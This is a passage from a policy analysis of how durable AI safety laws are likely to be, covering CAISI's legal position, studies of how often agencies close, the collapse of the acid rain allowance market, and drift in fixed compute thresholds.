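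The desire to raise rivals' costs looks weakest as an explanation for federal policy. OpenAI wants federal duties to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and says they should not entrench incumbents or be used to restrict open-weight models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) reports that a Senate draft would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies with such models. Such a law would burden those three but almost none of the companies trying to catch up with them. The three might still accept it to restrain one another.

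### How reliable these defenders are

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably oppose an outright repeal of SB 53, because a competitor could then drop its precautions. But they would not lose revenue from repeal, as accounting firms would if section 404(b) ended. A developer's support therefore depends heavily on who runs the company and on how its safety practices compare with its rivals'. OpenAI's changes of position since 2023 show how quickly that support can change.

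Their support is also partial. Both companies defend published safety frameworks, incident reports and annual audits. OpenAI withdraws its support when a state proposes frequent reviews of the models themselves. Philip Morris similarly supported FDA authority in general, then went to court over how the agency used it. Anthropic has been more consistent, but it too hesitated in 2024 over SB 1047, the strictest of the bills.

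Moral campaigners want more than this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) signed a letter to the Senate with Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and other groups. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies. They also insisted that Congress leave states free to go further than federal law.

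The coalition is most likely to split over that last demand. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that one safety group thought did too little about advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected. OpenAI called the draft a productive step, with many provisions "worthy of support".

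The Senate draft was stricter on developers. It would also have overridden state laws, but in return it would have given developers a legal duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

Anthropic has defended state laws against preemption before. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that offered no federal standard in its place. A bill that replaced state laws with a modest but permanent federal standard would be a harder test, because it would give Anthropic the national rule it says it prefers but end the states' power to demand more.

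## Legal form and agencies as protection for a reform

A company that supports an AI safety law may stop doing so when its leaders or its competitors change. The legal form of a measure can also protect it, because some forms are much harder to undo than others. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but repealing a federal statute takes majorities in both chambers of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's agreement.

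### From pledges to agencies

The forms below run from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Legal form | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company stops keeping it | Developers' testing agreements with CAISI |
| Executive order | The president signs another order | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| Agency rule | The agency proposes a repeal, considers public comments and defends its reasons in court | The SEC's definitions of which companies need an audit of their controls |
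| Statute | The legislature passes a new law | California's SB 53 |
| Statute with its own agency and funds | The legislature passes a new law and reassigns the agency's work; it cannot simply withhold an annual budget | The PCAOB, which collects fees from public companies and brokers |

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. He signed it in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement.

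In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reports, but never finalized it. A final rule would have taken longer to remove, although Congress can cancel a recent one quickly under the Congressional Review Act. California's legislators later put the same 10²⁶ threshold into SB 53, a state law that a president cannot cancel alone.

The ranking describes how hard a measure is to remove formally. In practice, presidents often leave a predecessor's orders in force, and legislators can ruin a statute without repealing it, for example by starving a programme of resources, as Patashnik and Zelizer mention. They also doubt that reformers can lock in a policy through its design, a strategy political scientists call "deck stacking". A reform's opponents often win some of the design choices, and later officials can override the rest.

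### How often agencies and laws die

The best-known evidence that agencies rarely disappear comes from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 agencies that existed within federal departments in 1923 were still there in 1973, a loss of about 0.3% a year.

His method made agencies look more durable than they were. Because he compared only two dates, he missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also left out agencies outside the main departments, which may be more vulnerable.

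*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) uses the government's official manual to track 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed (59%, though the article prints 62%). The agencies existed for a combined total of roughly 6,500 years, so the closure rate was about 4% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's figure.

Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if many of its staff carried on elsewhere. The study therefore measures how long organisations last, but their duties often last longer. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work.

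Lewis then estimated how various conditions affected an agency's risk of closure in a given year:

- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.
- The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began.
- It was about twice as high when the president and Congress shared the same party.
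- It was 236% higher after a complete switch from one party's control to the other's.
- Having a separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference.

A statute may protect an agency less than it appears to, because Congress is more likely to write a law for an agency that already has broad support, and that support could protect the agency anyway. An agency's risk of closure also does not simply fall as it gets older. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that closing an agency is costly and irreversible, so politicians wait to see how it performs.

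Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes created from 1971 onwards and found that their survival also depended on how much the party make-up of Congress had changed since their creation.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amended laws sooner if it had passed them under divided government or when the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they also found that simpler and less divisive laws lasted longer. Wide support at the final vote should therefore help a bipartisan AI law last, but a compromise between rival parties may contain terms that each side wants to reopen.

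The studies of agencies and laws cannot fully separate the effect of a measure's legal form from that of its popularity. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter* reduces this problem by comparing referendum proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, since the two groups should have had similar support. It estimates that the half-life of a policy is about 50 years. But policies that attracted more interest after the vote did not last as well. AI is attracting much more interest every year, so the 50-year estimate is probably too optimistic for AI safety rules.

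### CAISI without a statute

CAISI outlived Biden's order because the Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under powers the department already had. The new administration renamed it and had it continue testing models. Lewis did not count a name change alone as a termination.

Lewis's estimates suggest that CAISI's yearly risk of closure roughly tripled in January 2025, when a president from the other party took office and his party controlled Congress. But three times the average rate is only about 12% a year, so most agencies in that position would last at least two years. CAISI's survival is therefore weak evidence that it has strong defenders. The comparison is also rough, because Lewis excluded offices too small to be listed in the government's manual.

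CAISI has lost influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for 2026 at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that CAISI announced the agreements on 5 May. Later that month, without explanation, the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website about them. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

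Other parts of the government also began to do similar work. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration restricted access to them. But no law required officials to consider CAISI's results, which Transformer found had little effect on the decision.

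Several members of Congress want to give CAISI a firmer legal basis. The 16 June draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The centre would define which models count as frontier systems and test them under voluntary agreements. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any discussion between agencies about AI policy.

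The draft would still leave the centre vulnerable. It gives the centre no power to regulate and does not stop the commerce secretary from dismissing the director. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and the centre would need companies' consent to release information they had supplied. The whole section would expire after five years. The draft authorises money, but Congress would have to provide it separately.

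The House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that supporters had wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule limited them to $20 million. Representative Lieu's office has published another bill, which includes a section that would write CAISI into statute.

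Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft would have authorised the full $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. It lost the support of most Democrats because of its preemption clause. The committee's bill calls for a study of moving CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and some legislators have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State. St. George (2026) reported in mid-September, in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

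### The British and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has no statute either. It is part of a government department, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. It also cannot force developers to submit their models. Yet it seems to have more influence than CAISI. By Transformer's count, it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published weaknesses that the British institute found in their recent models, but neither listed any found by CAISI.

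The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the three. The European Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act then gave the Commission powers, which it exercises through the office, to demand information from the developers of the most capable models, evaluate those models and impose fines. The Act applies in every member state (Schiff 2026, *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*). The European Parliament and the member governments would have to change the law to remove these powers, whereas a hostile president could close CAISI with an internal order.

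But the Commission could reorganise or understaff the office without changing the Act. Comparing Britain and the United States also suggests that money and political access can matter more than legal form while a government is friendly. A statute becomes more valuable when the government turns hostile, and neither country's institute has one.

### How an agency gains defenders

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science and technology, in 1995, even though it had created the agency by statute in 1972. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber 1998) argues that the new Republican majority chose it for closure because it had a tiny budget, little public visibility and no constituency. Its budget was about $22 million a year, slightly more than the House bill would authorise for CAISI.

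*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares that office with three other agencies that Congress tried to eliminate. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission also closed. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to its vibrant network of supporters. The endowment gave grants to arts organisations across the country, and many legislators therefore had constituents who would notice its loss.

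Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) offers one explanation of how an expert agency could build such support. In his account, the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture won the freedom to start new programmes in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, after they had gained a reputation for doing things that nobody else in government could do. Their admirers came from many groups, which made it hard for a politician to dismiss the agencies as one faction's project.

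CAISI has begun to gain such a reputation through its published tests of Chinese models. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. He praised its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and called its staff a "trusted resource" for American developers. This is one of the clearest signs of policy feedback from any of the AI measures, because a senator from the party that inherited CAISI found its work useful and defended it when the administration restricted that work.

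CAISI has other supporters besides Budd. The America First Policy Institute is closely aligned with Trump, but its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* urges Congress to authorise CAISI and protect its mission from political turnover. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, considers CAISI's budget too small for the tasks the administration has given it. Members of the House argued in ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that CAISI should be funded because it helped American competitiveness.

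These supporters mostly value CAISI for national security and competition with China. They might defend the organisation while caring little about the original aim of preventing AI catastrophes. Their support did not stop the administration from banning publication, which was CAISI's best means of winning more supporters.

Other potential defenders have less reason to act. CAISI's staff understand its work best, but there are few of them, and AI companies can offer them better pay. Other government agencies would have more reason to defend CAISI if they relied on its findings, as British agencies appear to rely on those of their own institute. But the June order gave some of that work to the intelligence and security agencies instead.

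CAISI provides developers with a useful service. The Department of Commerce describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and having one federal tester could save companies from dealing with several. But CAISI does not certify models as safe. A company that had paid to earn a government seal would have a commercial reason to keep the body that issued it, and would lose much more if that body closed than a company that had only received private advice.

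### When the experts change jobs

People can carry a reform into other institutions even if its legal form stays the same. For example, contributors to Ziosi and colleagues' guide to SB 53 have since joined California's emergency office, Anthropic and OpenAI.

On a favourable reading, such moves help the law survive. An official who helped explain the law knows its purpose and will notice if a report omits something important. People inside the companies can explain that purpose to managers who might see the law as paperwork. Few people understand both frontier AI and California's law, so any serious effort to enforce it will probably recruit from the same small group.

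On a less favourable reading, these moves leave too few independent people to assess the law. An official may hesitate to challenge former colleagues at a developer, or may hope to work there later. The companies also gain people who know where the law is vague. The successful agencies Carpenter describes drew support from many groups, but this network is narrow, and a hostile politician could easily portray it as a clique.

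Job moves alone do not show which reading is right. Better evidence would be whether the emergency office questions incomplete reports from developers that employ former colleagues of its staff, and whether those developers write clearer safety frameworks than the law requires.

### The case against making AI rules permanent

Experts may be wrong about which AI rules work, and an entrenched mistake is hard to correct. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Entrenchment also raises a democratic objection, because if a small network wins a rule and makes it difficult to repeal, voters who had little say in it may struggle to change it later.

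According to Schiff, European Union policymakers had spent years on AI rules when generative AI became popular in late 2022 and surprised many of them. They quickly changed the draft AI Act to cover the new models. Schiff expects major updates to be harder now that the Act is law.

Constant change also causes problems. Companies are slow to invest in complying with a rule they expect to disappear, and a rule that ends too soon may never produce the evidence legislators need to judge it. This is a good argument for protecting SB 53's reporting duties, since incident reports would be useful under many theories of what makes AI dangerous, but a weaker one for protecting any particular safety test.

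One answer is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Cato Institute has argued for applying such clauses to federal agencies generally. It points out that about 10% of American business establishments close each year, while the government has no regular method for closing agencies that are no longer useful. Lewis's figures imply that agencies close less than half as often as businesses do, but more often than people tend to think.

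A sunset clause gives opponents a large advantage, because they need only block a renewal, and blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. It also invites lobbying each time the law comes up for renewal, as expiring tax breaks did after 1986. A scheduled review requires officials to examine the law and recommend changes by a set date, but the law continues if legislators do nothing. Legislators may therefore ignore the review and leave an outdated rule in force.

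Legislators could also make the agency permanent and let it revise the technical details. Schiff notes that the AI Act lets the Commission update its guidelines and the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. But an agency could also use this power to loosen definitions, as the SEC did when it used its filing categories to exempt more companies from audits. Requiring public reasons and a comment period for each change would make it harder to weaken the rules unnoticed, but would also slow updates.

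The House bill on CAISI combines these approaches oddly. The director could update the definition of a frontier system whenever necessary, which suits a fast-changing technology, but the centre would lose its statutory basis after five years. The time limit may have made the bill easier to support, and renewal would give Congress a chance to expand the centre's powers. But the limit would also make the centre's future depend on a vote at about the time its staff had become experienced enough to be hard to replace.

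## The acid rain allowance market and its collapse

Congress has never repealed Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which created a national market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, but the market collapsed between 2005 and 2012. Meanwhile, sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell far below the law's limit and have stayed there. Asking only whether the reform survived makes it easy to miss this difference between the fate of the market and that of its purpose.

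### A cap and a market

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants forms acid in the air, which falls as acid rain. Earlier clean air rules helped cause the problem. To meet local limits set in the 1970s, utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys, which spared the nearest towns but spread the gas tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

The main account of what followed is *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, by the economists Schmalensee and Stavins (2012). Schmalensee is not a neutral observer, because he helped prepare President George H. W. Bush's acid rain proposal and negotiate it with the Senate, as Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) disclose.

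Title IV capped total emissions. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled one in the continental United States, and limited their emissions to about 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government issued "allowances", each letting a plant emit one ton. Existing plants received most of them free, based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) holds back 2.8% of allowances for a yearly auction that anyone can enter, including environmental groups (EPA, 2026).

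A plant could use its allowances, sell them or save them for later years. Monitoring equipment measured its emissions continuously. Owners paid a fine of $2,000 for every ton their allowances did not cover, and almost every plant complied.

Trading saves money because some plants can cut pollution more cheaply than others. In a made-up example, plants A and B each emit 10,000 tons a year and receive 6,000 allowances. A can cut its emissions for $150 a ton by switching to cleaner coal, but B would spend $600 a ton. If each plant had to cut 4,000 tons itself, A would pay $600,000 and B would pay $2.4 million.

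Now suppose A cuts 8,000 tons, at a cost of $1.2 million, and earns it all back by selling its 4,000 spare allowances to B for $300 each. B pays $1.2 million, half what its own cuts would have cost. The two plants still emit 12,000 tons between them, but the total cost of the cuts falls from $3 million to $1.2 million. However, people who live downwind of B breathe the same air as before, an objection that later mattered in court.

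### Why the market looked secure

*The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan et al., 2012) describes Title IV as the first large-scale use of allowance trading to control pollution in any country. The program worked well for a decade. Power plants cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that trading cost between 15% and 90% less than conventional regulation would have. The range is wide because researchers compared trading with different alternatives.

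Costs were also well below the forecasts, partly by luck. Congress had deregulated railway freight between 1976 and 1980, and by 1993 the average rate for carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants had more than halved. About a third of the early fall in emissions was due to cheaper rail freight and would have happened without Title IV.

In 2008 Patashnik counted emissions trading among the reforms that had lasted, with good reason by the standards of *Reforms at Risk*. Utilities had adapted their boilers to burn western coal or installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases. They also held saved allowances they could sell. Brokers earned money from the trades, and EPA regarded the programme as one of its successes.

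But most of this investment depended on strict sulphur limits, not on trading. A scrubber helps a plant meet almost any sulphur limit, whether or not its owner can sell allowances, so unlike an airline's hub, it keeps its value without an open market. Only the saved allowances and the brokers' businesses depended on the market.

### A cap the agency could not lower

In 1990 nobody had credible estimates of what different caps would achieve. The Bush administration and Congress settled on a reduction that was large enough to satisfy environmental groups and stopped roughly where further cuts were expected to become much more expensive. Over the next decade, researchers found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were killing people. Later estimates put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the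 benefits came from better human health, and very little from healthier lakes and forests.

These findings strongly supported a lower cap, and regulators could see from the allowance price that further cuts would be cheap. But Title IV gave EPA no power to lower the cap, and the result was policy drift.

President George W. Bush proposed a much lower cap in 2002 in the Clear Skies Act, which died in a Senate committee in March 2005. Two months later, EPA tried to reach the same result without Congress by issuing the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered 28 eastern states and Washington, D.C. EPA based the rule on a different part of the Clean Air Act, which requires each state to stop pollution that contributes significantly to another state's failure to meet air quality standards. According to *Clean Air After the CAIR Decision* (McCarthy, Parker and Meltz 2008), many people considered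 the rule the administration's most significant environmental measure.

EPA wanted to keep the existing market, so it let plants use Title IV allowances to comply with the new rule. Plants that joined the new trading scheme would have to give up two allowances for every ton they emitted from 2010, and nearly three from 2015. Companies could save allowances issued earlier and use them under the new rule. Traders therefore expected allowances to become scarce, and the price rose sharply.

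| Date | Price of one allowance | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 auction | $273 | Congress was considering the Clear Skies bill |
| 2005 auction | $703 | Traders expected a lower cap |
| Peak, 2005 | Over $1,200 | EPA had issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule |
| 2008 auction | $390 | States and utilities were challenging the rule in court |
| 11 July 2008 | $315, falling to $115 in a day | The court struck down the rule |
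| 2009 auction | $70 | EPA was working on a replacement |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 | EPA had issued the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule |
| 2023 auction | $0.04 | Two bidders bought 73,000 of the 125,000 allowances on offer |
| 2026 auction | None | Nobody bid |

The prices to 2012 come from Schmalensee and Stavins, and the later ones from EPA's *2023 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2023) and *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026). The auction prices are for allowances that buyers could use immediately.

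The new rule explains only part of the peak. In 2005 track failures held up deliveries of western coal, and hurricanes Katrina and Rita disrupted natural gas supplies. As a result, some power companies burned more high-sulphur coal and needed more allowances. The price fell as these shortages eased, and it had lost most of its peak value before the court ruled.

### The utilities' victory in court

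The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the entire rule in July 2008, partly because allowance trading did not guarantee cleaner air for the people downwind of any particular plant. In *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the judges pointed out that power plants in Alabama could in theory buy enough allowances to cover all their emissions, and so do nothing for Davidson County, North Carolina, where their pollution was contributing to unhealthy air. EPA's modelling predicted that the relevant plants would reduce their emissions. But the agency had measured the benefit for the region as a whole, while the law required each state to deal with its own contribution to pollution in other states.

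Several utilities that held Title IV allowances had sued to stop EPA from taking them out of circulation, and the court agreed that no law gave EPA this power. The utilities kept their allowances, but the ruling removed the main reason to expect that allowances would become scarce. Under Title IV alone, a plant needed only one allowance per ton, and the industry had already met the national cap in 2007.

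Utilities could sue without defeating their own interests because they were polluters as well as owners of allowances. A higher price helped companies with many allowances to spare but hurt those that expected to buy them. From 2010, EPA's rule would also have halved the tons of emissions that a plant's yearly allocation covered. The companies that sued were defending their permission to emit rather than the allowance market.

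Even utilities with surplus allowances may have had less at stake than the allowances' market value. In 1990 state regulators set electricity prices based on utilities' costs, and the designers of Title IV assumed that the value of free allowances would pass to customers. To the extent that this happened, the gains went to millions of households that had probably never heard of allowances and so would not have defended the market.

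EPA was the market's most active defender. It told the court that it had built the new rule on Title IV partly to preserve a "highly successful" programme, and environmental groups joined the case on its side. The judges accepted that this aim might be valid, but said it was not one of the purposes for which Congress had given EPA power over interstate pollution. Support that might have mattered a lot to legislators therefore did not count in court.

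The law also gave allowance holders little protection. According to the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an allowance "does not constitute a property right", and nothing limits the government's authority to cancel it. This clause would have helped Congress lower the cap without compensating anyone. Under the same section, holding allowances does not excuse a plant from other air pollution rules, so stricter rules could make allowances worthless without any change to Title IV.

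North Carolina had not argued that all trading was illegal, and the law review note *A Remedy Even the Plaintiffs Don't Like* argues that even the parties that sued did not want to lose the whole rule. In December 2008 the court put the rule back in force until EPA could replace it, because removing it would have meant dirtier air in the meantime, according to ELR's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). But the court had not changed its mind about unlimited trading between states, and the allowance price kept falling.

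EPA completed the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in July 2011. It gave each state its own cap and allowed only limited trading across state lines. Plants could no longer use Title IV allowances to meet the binding limit on their emissions. More litigation delayed the rule until 2015, but allowance prices collapsed before it took effect. EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2011) records that in one of the agency's two auctions that year, a student group at the University of Tampa bid $25 each for 40 allowances, while the broker Evolution Markets won almost all the rest with a bid of 16 cents each.

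Congress could have rescued the market by letting EPA lower the Title IV cap and keep national trading, but by the time the market needed that help, emissions trading had become a partisan issue. In 1990, 87% of Republicans in each chamber had voted for the amendments. In 2009, the House passed a bill to create a similar market for carbon dioxide, but only 4% of its Republicans voted for it. Opponents called the idea "cap-and-tax", and the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins find it ironic that conservatives attacked a method that Republican administrations had developed.

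The court may only have hastened the market's collapse. EPA was also preparing limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, and these limits did not allow trading. Schmalensee and Stavins expected them to leave only a minimal market for sulphur allowances when they took effect in 2015 or 2016. The programme's success may also have weakened the market, because once most plants had made their cheap emissions cuts, they had less to gain from trading with one another. *The Clean Air Act's Use of Market Mechanisms* (2019) is fairly generous, concluding that such markets can last long enough to meet ambitious goals but may adapt badly to change.

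### Clean air without the market

Power plants emitted 5.17 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 2010 and 0.60 million tons in 2024, according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025). The 2024 figure is about 7% of the Title IV cap. Emissions fell partly because of the Cross-State rule and the toxic emissions limits, and partly because cheap natural gas replaced much of the coal. None of these depended on a price for Title IV allowances. Many of the scrubbers that utilities bought while the market was active kept working after it collapsed.

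The legal framework is still in place in 2026. EPA runs the acid rain programme alongside the Cross-State rule, and plants must still monitor their emissions and hold allowances for them. PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) reports that the government adjusted the fine for inflation, raising it to about $5,200 a ton for 2026. On 31 March EPA offered 250,000 allowances at its 34th annual auction, but the auction brought in no money.

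Whether this reform survived therefore has three different answers, depending on whether one looks at the statute, the allowance market or sulfur dioxide emissions. Monitors measure the emissions, but AI safety laws have no equivalent measure. If California stopped requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, the public would struggle to tell whether the companies had kept their precautions or dropped them.

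Low emissions are also less secure than they were. Reilly (2026) reports in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-fired plants rose by 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000. Coal-fired generation grew by 13% that year, partly because demand for electricity rose, and the Trump administration kept some plants open past their planned retirement dates. In February 2026, the EPA repealed the 2024 amendments to the toxic emissions limits but kept the original limits (EPA, 2026). The president had already exempted 71 plants from the stricter rules. Amanda Levin of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that sulphur emissions had grown disproportionately at those plants. The EPA replied that the toxic limits had little or nothing to do with sulphur dioxide.

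Title IV would do little to stop a further rise in emissions. Coal plants could emit more than ten times as much as they did in 2025 before reaching the national cap. Scrubbers cost money to run, and with allowances nearly free, running them saves a utility almost nothing. EPA has also stopped its roughly quarterly updates of a spreadsheet showing each plant's emissions. Plants still report the data, but Reilly's news organisation needed help from a former EPA employee to extract the 2025 figures.

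## Policy drift and fixed compute thresholds in AI law

The main AI safety laws depend on a threshold for the amount of computation a company uses to train a model. This threshold is a fixed number, like the national limit on sulphur dioxide. But AI developers change their methods much faster than power plant operators do, so the threshold can go out of date within a few years.

### Change without an amendment

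Policy drift is a change in a policy's operation or effects without a significant change to the policy itself. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the idea to explain why American welfare programmes had survived repeated attempts to cut them but protected people from fewer of the risks they faced. Congress had left most of the rules alone while jobs became less secure and more families had a single parent.

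Repeal and erosion require someone to act, but drift requires only that nobody updates the rule. Between 2009 and 2025, inflation cut the purchasing power of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour by about a third, without a vote in Congress.

Drift can still be deliberate. A 1974 law on employee benefits contained a little-noticed clause that stopped states from regulating health plans that employers paid for directly. Hacker describes companies rushing to set up such plans to escape state rules. They then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was much easier than passing a new law.

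In his account, drift is most likely when a policy leaves officials little discretion and the political system makes new laws hard to pass. A number written into a statute leaves officials almost no discretion. New laws are usually hard to pass in Congress. They are easier to pass in California, because one party controls both the legislature and the governorship.

Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, traced how drift affected later politics in labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. In all four areas, it created demand for change. Groups that had relied on the old policy had to adapt or decline, and new groups formed to represent people it served badly. But drift also narrowed the options, because the old policy stayed in force and its critics had to work around it, often through state governments, courts or agencies. These workarounds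 caused problems of their own. The federal minimum wage fits this pattern. About 30 states have set higher minimums, but employers elsewhere can still legally pay $7.25 an hour.

Galvin and Hacker chose cases in which drift was large and lasted for decades, so their findings are weaker evidence about how often a smaller or newer case provokes any response.

### Why the laws count computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

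6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of large models. It is above the European Union's threshold but below the American ones.

A developer chooses both quantities before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether a law will apply. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists, but compute is a useful guide to them, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks.

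High thresholds also exempt most small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same price per operation, a model at the American threshold would have cost about three times as much.

### Who can change the number

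| Measure | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Who can change the compute number | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or member governments object | Still 10²⁵ |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | The commerce secretary | Revoked; the secretary's 2024 proposal had kept 10²⁶ |
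| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | The legislature | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the audit | The legislature | Not yet in force |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which gives regulators some protection against drift even if the number stays the same.

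California's legislators considered giving an agency similar power but decided against it. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, describes an amendment that would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a later California Assembly analysis. By September 2025, the bill provided only for advice to the legislature, one of several changes that narrowed it in response to opposition (California Assembly).

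The California Department of Technology is responsible for giving that advice and took public comments until 1 June 2026. It must review the revenue test as well as the compute threshold, and consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The state's tracker for official reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed by August 2026.

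Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft would define a large frontier developer by the same $500 million in revenue, Roll Call reports. The Senate draft would use a model's capabilities, and the House Science Committee's bill would leave the definition to CAISI's director.

### When a powerful model falls below the line

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations will take

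10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

A model trained at exactly the threshold will therefore have an equal below it almost at once. Larger models take longer to match. If a model used *k* × 10²⁶ operations, its equal reaches the threshold when *g*ᵗ = *k*, which is after

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so *k* is 5. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the usual rate of improvement at a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, which makes *g* about 1.68. The table also includes two faster rates, chosen for illustration.

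| Yearly factor *g* | Operations needed to match a 10²⁶ model after two years | Time until Grok 4's equal falls to 10²⁶ | Time until it falls to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
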